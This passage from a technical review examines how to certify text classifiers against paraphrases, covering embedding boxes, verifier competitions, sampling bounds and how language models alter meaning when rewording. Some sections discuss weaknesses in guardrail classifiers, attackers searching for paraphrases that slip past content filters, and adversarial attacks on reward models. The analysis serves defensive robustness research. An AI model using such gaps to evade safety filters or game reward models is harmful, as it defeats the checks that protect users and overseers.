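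The annotators' judgements suggest that such cases are common. The 3,400 robot boxes contain 12,223 Vicuna paraphrases, an average of 3.6 per box. If one in five is wrong, independently of the others, about 55% of the boxes contain at least one wrong paraphrase (1 − 0.8^3.6 ≈ 0.55). The share among verified boxes may be lower, because a wrong paraphrase often lies far from the original and makes the box larger and harder to verify, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.1%.

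### Proposed remedies

The main remedy Casadio and colleagues propose is to discard every variant whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. With the small encoder, this removed 33% of Vicuna's robot paraphrases and 8% of its medical ones, but less than 1% of the word edits. The average box volume shrank by a factor of more than 700,000 on both datasets. After retraining, verifiability rose from 15.92% to 21.89% on the robot data and from 70.61% to 73.47% on the medical data.

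The filter did not reduce embedding error. After filtering, the number of robot boxes that contained a wrong sentence rose from one to three, and the number of wrong sentences inside them rose from 72 to 101. More boxes were verified after filtering, which explains part of the increase, and the counts are too small to show a trend. But they provide no evidence that the filter removes the right variants.

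Using the encoder's vectors to judge the variants is also circular. The filter keeps a misleading paraphrase if the encoder wrongly places it close to the original, and discards a faithful but unusual one if the encoder places it far away, although unusual wording is what a robustness certificate most needs to cover. On the robot data, the share of paraphrases kept ranged from 67% to 82% across the three encoders. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings hardly match the optimistic similarity scores, but they did not have people rate the paraphrases that remained after filtering.

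They also measured how many words and word sequences each paraphrase shares with its original. This can help find copied text or invented additions, but low overlap is not necessarily a fault, since a good paraphrase may use few of the same words.

Another option is a zonotope, a tighter shape formed by adding line segments in different directions to a central point. Its sides can slant in ways that a box's cannot. With the verifier CORA, verifiability was 55.73% for zonotopes and 29.10% for rotated boxes. Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which are stronger verifiers, do not support zonotopes, so the gain with them is unknown. A tighter shape also leaves less empty space, so it would probably contain fewer new sentences, both right and wrong.

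Casadio and colleagues suggest passing any question that the filter recognises to a simple rule-based system instead of the chatbot. This avoids having to verify the chatbot, which is far too large for current verifiers. Questions outside the verified boxes would still depend on the classifier's ordinary accuracy, with no guarantee.

### Later work with boxes

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the software library that Casadio and colleagues used to produce their boxes, partly to bring language tasks into competitions between verifiers. Casadio and colleagues entered a collection of boxes called safeNLP in the 2024 competition, and it is still in use. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), safeNLP consists of 1,080 boxes from the robot and medical data, and each verifier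 has 20 seconds per box. Its two networks are among the smaller ones in the competition, where the largest has 138 million parameters.

The competition tests only the geometric part of the problem. A verifier earns 10 points for proving that a box is safe or for finding a point in it with the wrong label, even if no sentence has that point as its vector. The scores can show that verifiers are improving, but they don't depend on which sentences the boxes contain.

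Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied rotated boxes to guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful messages to or from a language model. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew the box around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts rather than the paraphrases of one sentence. The vectors come from the model's last hidden layer, so only one step remains, a weighted sum followed by a function that never decreases. Interval bound propagation is exact for this step, so it gives the true lowest score in the box. The computation is almost instant even for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it covers none of the layers that produce the vectors.

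No classifier passed, whether Kezins and colleagues used a single box or one for each cluster of texts. They call the failures "safety holes". But some of the texts that define the boxes already had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the alarm thresholds, and a box that contains a misclassified text can never pass. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed these failures in readable form, whereas the worst point of a box cannot be turned back into text.

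Coverage was also poor for the largest model. The Llama classifier detected all 100 toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back, but its box contained only 23 of them. Using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28. The researchers conclude that the model spreads its representations of harmful text over a wide region.

Much of the effect may come from the number of dimensions. If a new text comes from the same source as the 9,900 that define the box, its chance of falling outside their range in any one coordinate is 2/9,901. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so if they were independent, about 44% of new texts would fall inside the box, regardless of how the model represents harm. For the standard version of GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured.

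Their alternative to boxes is to fit bell-shaped distributions to the toxic texts' vectors and compute the share of the fitted distribution above the alarm threshold. With the thresholds that best balanced missed texts against false alarms, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distribution and do not guarantee anything about a particular text. For BERT, lowering the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the share to 100%, but the classifier's accuracy on the test texts fell from 90% to 70.5% because it raised many more false alarms.

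## Paraphrase generators that rewrite the whole sentence

A perturbation set can consist of the sentences that a paraphrase generator produces from an input x. A person can read each sentence and a classifier can label it, so there is no embedding gap, whereas it is hard to tell which sentences lie inside a box of vectors. However, nobody can bound a classifier's output over everything such a generator might produce, so any guarantee has to come from running the generator and checking the results.

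### Back-translation and sentence templates

Back-translation makes paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, started from over 50 million pairs, each containing an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English.

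Back-translation, used as a generator, mostly replaces single words. For example, it turned "something else far more pleasurable" into "something else much more enjoyable". Its output had the same overall sentence structure as the input in 28.7% of cases. Its perturbation set therefore overlaps with what synonym lists cover.

Iyyer and colleagues wanted larger changes of structure, so they trained a generator that takes the desired structure as a second input:

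1. A parser analyses the grammar of every sentence in the collection. The top two levels of the analysis form a template. The template of "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
2. One network learns to expand a template into a complete grammatical structure that suits a given sentence.
3. A second network learns to express the sentence in that structure, word by word.
4. A filter discards outputs that share too few word sequences with the original or whose sentence vector is too different.

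They kept the 20 most frequent templates. If the generator writes one sentence per template, S(x) has at most 20 members, and a computer can check them all.

To test classifiers, they compared ten templates, chosen at random from the 20, with the ten most probable back-translations. The classifiers were LSTMs for SST and for SICK, an entailment collection of short, simple sentences. The table shows how many held-out examples the classifier got right as written but wrong in at least one paraphrase, before and after they added paraphrases of the same kind to the training data. The last column gives crowd workers' judgments of 100 of the paraphrases that caused these errors.

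| Data | Generator | Fooled before (%) | Fooled after (%) | Label still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2 | 20.0 | 68.1 |
| SST | Templates | 41.8 | 31.4 | 77.1 |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4 | 11.2 | 81.0 |
| SICK | Templates | 33.8 | 19.8 | 77.7 |

Some of these failures are real errors by the classifier, which changed its answer when "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Others come from the generator, which in one case dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from a favourable review. If each affected SST sentence had a single failing paraphrase, about 32% of sentences would have a valid failure with templates (0.418 × 0.771) and about 14% with back-translation.

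Iyyer and colleagues warn that the improvement after training applies only to the templates they used. Restricting the generator to 20 templates makes an exact check possible but leaves out most of the ways to restructure a sentence.

### Paraphrasing by prompt

Current language models can paraphrase without special training. *PTEB* (2025), a test of sentence encoders, uses a prompt that begins "Rephrase the following text while keeping its original meaning". A perturbation set built this way depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so it changes if the provider replaces the model.

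A language model gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so with unrestricted sampling it could write any text up to the length limit. Given a favourable review, it could produce "An awful film, and I hardly recommend it" as a paraphrase. No useful classifier can give all these texts the same label. Common settings exclude the least probable words at each step, which makes the set of possible texts smaller but still far too large to list. A sensible guarantee has to account for how likely the generator is to write each text.

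### One sentence and five paraphrases

The favourable review "When the plot slows down, the actors save the film" has ten words. A good generator might write any of these paraphrases:

| Change | Paraphrase | Words | Possible by word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single synonym | When the plot slows down, the actors save the movie. | 10 | Yes |
| Clause reordering | The actors save the film when the plot slows down. | 10 | No |
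| Passive voice | When the plot slows down, the film is saved by the actors. | 12 | No |
| Idiom | When the plot runs out of steam, the actors save the film. | 12 | No |
| Split sentence | The plot slows down at times. Then the actors save the film. | 12 | No |

Ye and colleagues define a swap set as one that only replaces words in place, so every variant of a ten-word review has ten words, however long the lists are. The set can't include the last three paraphrases because there is no list for an eleventh or twelfth word.

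The reordered sentence has the same length as the original but a different word in each of the ten positions. Synonym lists would include it only if the list for "when" contained "the" and the list for "plot" contained "save", and such lists would also allow a lot of nonsense. An edit-distance set with a large enough radius contains all five paraphrases, but it also contains sentences that give the opposite verdict, such as "the actors ruin the film".

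Some classifiers are robust to reordering without a separate certificate for it. The bag-of-words model of Jia and colleagues ignores word order, so a certificate for word swaps also covers every reordering of every allowed variant, including reorderings that change the meaning, such as "When the film slows down, the actors save the plot".

A generator's set may not contain the whole swap set either. The template generator rarely replaces words, so it might never produce the version with "movie". Even a generator that can produce all five versions may produce only two or three in a small sample.

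### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the generator produces 20 paraphrases of a review and the classifier labels them all correctly. Like an exhaustive check of a small synonym set, this result is exact for those 20 paraphrases, but by itself it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any other paraphrase correctly.

If the paraphrases are independent random samples, statistics can extend the result to the generator as a whole. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure for certifying language models, which is to draw N independent inputs, count the successes and compute a confidence interval for the true success rate. The interval usually comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities.

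The calculation is short when there are no failures. If the generator writes a failing paraphrase with probability f, the chance that n samples contain none is (1 − f)^n. For 95% confidence, the upper bound on f is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 300 and no failures, f is 0.0099, so fewer than 1% of the generator's paraphrases cause a failure, at 95% confidence. The bound is about 9.5% for 30 samples and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure among 300 raises it to about 1.6%. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so with no failures in 300 samples its upper limit is 1.2%. Its lower limit is zero, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls trivial. The sample can't distinguish a classifier that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand paraphrases.

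The 5% is the risk that an unlucky sample makes the bound wrong, as with randomized smoothing. Even when the bound is right, up to 1% of the paraphrases may still fail, whereas a correct smoothing certificate allows no exceptions.

Those exceptions matter if an attacker is looking for them. Suppose one paraphrase in 1,000 makes the classifier call a favourable review unfavourable. The chance that 300 samples miss all such paraphrases is 74% (0.999^300). An attacker who generates 1,000 paraphrases and tries each one has a 63% chance of finding one, and one is enough. The attacker can also write a paraphrase by hand or use a different generator. A bound on the average failure rate therefore can't rule out a paraphrase that fools the classifier. It shows only that the generator rarely writes one.

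*Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a paraphrase generator to expose factual errors in language models, reports how often a single paraphrase causes a failure and the share of questions for which at least one of five paraphrases does. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of causing a failure, the second figure would be 23%.

Each bound also applies to only one input. Checking 1,000 reviews takes 300,000 paraphrases, and on average up to 50 of the resulting bounds could be wrong. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold, each can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong, which takes 986 clean samples per review.

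### Stopping early and changing generators

Wang, Shi and colleagues developed a more flexible version of this test in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026). They use it to check whether further training has made a language model less reliable, but the statistics apply to any check that each paraphrase either passes or fails.

Their audit first searches a batch of paraphrases for a failure. If it finds none, it draws fresh samples for the statistical test. After t samples without a failure, the lower bound on the pass rate is

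L = η^(1/t),

where η is the accepted risk of error. With η = 5% and t = 300, L is 0.99, the same result as before. If a sample fails, L drops to zero and the audit reports the failure. Wang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − η, the bound is correct after every sample, so an auditor can watch the results and stop at any time. To reach a pass rate of 99% at 95% confidence, the auditor needs 299 clean samples.

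They also prove that an auditor can test several generators and apply the lowest resulting bound to every one, without making η stricter. This bound also holds for any mixture of the generators.

If the paraphrases come from a different source, the bound L falls by the total variation distance r, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. If L is 0.99 and r is 0.05, at least 94% of the new paraphrases pass. The audit does not measure r, so r needs a separate justification, which is difficult to give for paraphrases written by people. If people mostly write sentences that the generator would hardly ever produce, r is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

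### Guarantees averaged over many inputs

In 2026, researchers also published guarantees that hold on average over new texts from the same source. These don't require a separate test of every new text, but they provide less assurance about any one of them.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, give certificates for both single examples and populations. They estimate how random changes to a prompt shift the margin, which is the correct label's lead in score over its rivals. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 10% of the changes can move the margin more than about 3.2 standard deviations from its average after a change, whatever the distribution. An example with a large enough margin therefore keeps its label under at least 90% of the changes. With further assumptions, the method gives a lower bound on performance for altered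 prompts from the same source.

The bounds are low, although the researchers chose tasks on which the models had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the labels) of at least 70% before any changes. For changes of prompt format, the average bound for Qwen-3-8B was 2.0%. Correcting the model's scores for the average shift that the changes caused raised it to 37.9%. For typing errors, markup and invisible characters, the same correction raised it from 19.0% to 42.8%. The other two models reached at most 22.9%. The bounds are cautious, because the certified examples kept their correct labels under nearly all the changes tested. The method could in principle use paraphrases instead, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any.

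*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses paraphrases but offers a different kind of guarantee. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. After a language model reworded every test question, the sets contained the correct answer in 89.8% to 90.7% of cases on three collections of questions. This average guarantee can therefore hold after rewording, but it is weaker than a guarantee that the answer to each question stays the same, because a set may contain several answers and may change with the wording.

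### How often current models change the meaning

Every guarantee based on samples depends on the quality of the paraphrases. If 5% of a generator's outputs should have a different label from the original sentence, 300 samples will contain about 15 of them. A classifier can pass without a failure only by wrongly giving all 15 the original label. In about a fifth of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions, the original label was no longer correct.

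In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used much newer models to reword instructions for a robot arm. Claude Opus 5 wrote the paraphrases and was instructed to preserve every object, attribute, spatial relation and goal. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each paraphrase with the original, and a sentence encoder scored their similarity as a further check. Sonnet rejected some paraphrases with subtle errors, including one that told the robot to "drop" an object instead of placing it, although the encoder gave the two instructions a similarity of 0.93.

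One of the researchers then read 240 paraphrases that had passed both checks and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share by this person's standard is between about 27% and 39%. The standard was strict: a paraphrase kept the task only if a robot that carried out the original instruction exactly would also have carried out the paraphrase exactly. The reader knew the study's hypotheses and nobody repeated the ratings, so another person might give a rather different figure. Many changes that alter a robot's task would also leave a sentiment label the same. Still, the ratings show that a second language model can approve paraphrases that a person would reject.

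Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured one particular change, which is how certain a statement sounds. Five language models paraphrased single sentences, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty. The share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty was:

| Model | Scientific findings (%) | Radiology reports (%) |
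|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 31.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 38.3 |

Across all rewriting tasks, most models made statements more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. In one radiology example, a possible explanation for a finding became a definite one. People often disagree about such differences (their agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect), but GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical annotator did, so the figures are informative but not precise. Changing "may be" to "is" rarely affects the label of a film review, but it could affect the label when a classifier sorts medical reports by urgency or certainty.

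Errors also build up when a model paraphrases its own paraphrases. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. A generator that always starts from the original input x avoids this buildup, just as fixed synonym lists avoid chains of swaps.

A language model asked only for small corrections can still change the meaning of a text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three language models student essays about self-driving cars and an expert's comments, and asked for various kinds of revision. One student had written that the technology's advantages do not outweigh its disadvantages, so America may not be ready for it. A revision for grammar alone said that the disadvantages do not outweigh the advantages, which reverses the comparison. The models were revising essays, not paraphrasing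 sentences, so the result shows only that an instruction to leave the content alone does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved.

Content filters are a harder case because the wording itself can determine the label. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences containing slang, insults or slurs, without telling it to soften them. Ten linguistic experts then classified originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. The category stayed the same for 87.1% of formal or polite sentences, 51.8% of informal ones, 37.9% of derogatory ones and 15.6% of those with taboo language. Differences between experts may explain some of the changes, but the shift towards politer language is too consistent to be chance.

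If a paraphrase generator tends to make offensive text polite, its perturbation set is poorly suited to certifying a content filter. The set includes polite versions that no longer fit the original label and omits the offensive rewordings that someone would write to evade the filter. A more polite generator would make both problems worse, however fluent it was.

### Freezing and reviewing the paraphrases

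If a paraphrase generator is unreliable, researchers can run it once, have people remove the bad paraphrases, and finalize the list before testing any classifier. A computer can then check the classifier on every entry. The final set is hand-specified, although a trained model generated its first draft, much as trained word vectors supply the entries of synonym lists.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a very small list of this kind. Claude 3 Opus wrote four versions of a prompt that tells a language model how to evaluate texts. Human annotators reviewed them, and three annotators then judged whether the two versions in each pair called for the same task. Agreement was 0.78, well above the usual figures for whole-sentence paraphrases, perhaps because the question was narrow and there were few versions.

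Freezing the list makes it auditable again and keeps the test the same when the generator changes. Recording how each entry was produced also helps. Li and colleagues saved the names of the generator and judge, a fingerprint of the prompts, and the verdict and similarity score for each candidate. Their collection of about 1,400 paraphrases cost $7.25 to generate and judge. Human review is far more expensive than generation, which limits the size of a reviewed list.

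*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases for each of nearly 54,000 test questions, because manual paraphrasing would have been infeasible. Hauser and colleagues paid 50 cents for five ratings of a word swap in context. At that rate, reviewing these 270,000 paraphrases would cost about $135,000, and whole sentences probably take longer to rate. Reviewing a random sample would be cheaper. If 300 randomly chosen paraphrases contain no error, the full set has an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as before. This measures the quality of the set but does not remove the remaining errors.

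A frozen list of 20 paraphrases certifies only those 20 sentences, so any other phrasing of the same opinion has no guarantee. The list also applies only to the sentence for which it was made, whereas synonym lists can be reused. Once someone has checked the alternatives to "film", they can be used in any future review that contains the word, although some won't fit the context. Frozen paraphrase lists suit systems with a fixed set of inputs, such as a robot with ten commands or an evaluation prompt that never changes. A classifier for new film reviews would need a new list, and a new human check, for every text.

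Published lists can also end up in training data, so a classifier may score well only because it was trained on them. *PTEB* avoids this by generating new paraphrases for every evaluation, but people cannot review them in advance.

### Whether robustness carries over

Training on one kind of set would be more useful if it also protected against the other. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) partly tests whether it does. The models in the paper score texts instead of labelling them. Some rank search results, and others, called reward models, rate a chatbot's answers. In paraphrase training, a language model rewords each text, and the scoring model learns to give both versions similar scores.

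The researchers then attacked the models with simple string edits, with token swaps guided by gradients, and with words that a language model rates as plausible in context. They measured whether the attacks needed more edits as training got stronger, on a scale where 1 means that robustness always increases with training strength and 0 means no relationship. Against these three attacks, paraphrase training scored between −0.24 and 0.20, while training on simple string edits scored between 0.53 and 0.97. Paraphrase training also did little against inserted sentences, whose success rate against models that search a large collection fell only from 31.2% to 29.6%.

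Reward models were a partial exception. At medium training strength, attacks with plausible words needed 61 steps on average instead of 49, though they still succeeded 98.7% of the time. Unlike swaps from a synonym list, the swaps in these attacks don't have to preserve meaning, only raise the score of a bad text. Tamber and colleagues therefore show that agreement between ordinary paraphrases gives little protection against an adversarial search, but they don't measure robustness to listed synonyms. They also didn't test their models against paraphrase attacks, so the study leaves open whether training on swaps helps against them.

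Training on paraphrases can help a model handle paraphrases it has not seen. OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, completed 85.6% of its tasks when given the exact instructions from its training. A single paraphrase lowered this by 38.0 percentage points. After Li and colleagues trained the model on paraphrased instructions, the change was +2.0 points, both for paraphrases and for a more conversational set of phrasings kept out of training. The same amount of extra training on the original instructions still left a loss of 32.0 points.

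Part of this robustness may be unwanted. The model should have become less likely to complete the original task when given paraphrases that the human reader had judged to change it. On these paraphrases, the success of the model trained on paraphrases fell by 1.9 points, compared with 40.2 points for the model trained on the original instructions. The researchers note that they cannot tell from one person's strict labels whether the model had learned to ignore real differences. When given the instruction for a completely different task, it still relied on the instruction as much as before.

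The same study compares both kinds of edit on OpenVLA. Before the extra training, replacing words only with synonyms lowered the model's success by 14.8 points, while structural rewrites lowered it by 48.0. Among only the paraphrases that the reader had accepted, the losses were 16.9 and 48.8 points, so changed meanings don't explain the gap. A robustness test limited to synonyms would have missed most of the problem. But the model had seen only ten instructions in its final training, and a classifier trained on thousands of differently worded reviews would probably be less sensitive to structure.

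Comparisons on text classification are rarer and point in different directions. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) applied both kinds of edit to machine-generated text, and its method lost more accuracy under sentence paraphrasing than under synonym substitution. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition between detectors of machine-written text, the two were about equally hard, with reported results of 60.6% for paraphrased texts and 61.3% for texts with synonyms, even though the competitors had the code that made the changes. A paraphrase that changes the meaning is still a valid test for these detectors, because a machine still wrote the text. The results therefore show how strongly the edits affect detectors, but not how a sentiment or topic classifier responds to rewordings with the same meaning.

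None of these experiments tests a classifier certified over synonym lists on paraphrases of the same texts. Such a test would not require a new method. The interval-trained networks of Jia and colleagues are small and fast, so someone could take the 1,000 IMDB reviews from their tests, generate 20 paraphrases of each, have people remove those that change the sentiment, and compare the failure rates of certified and uncertified reviews.
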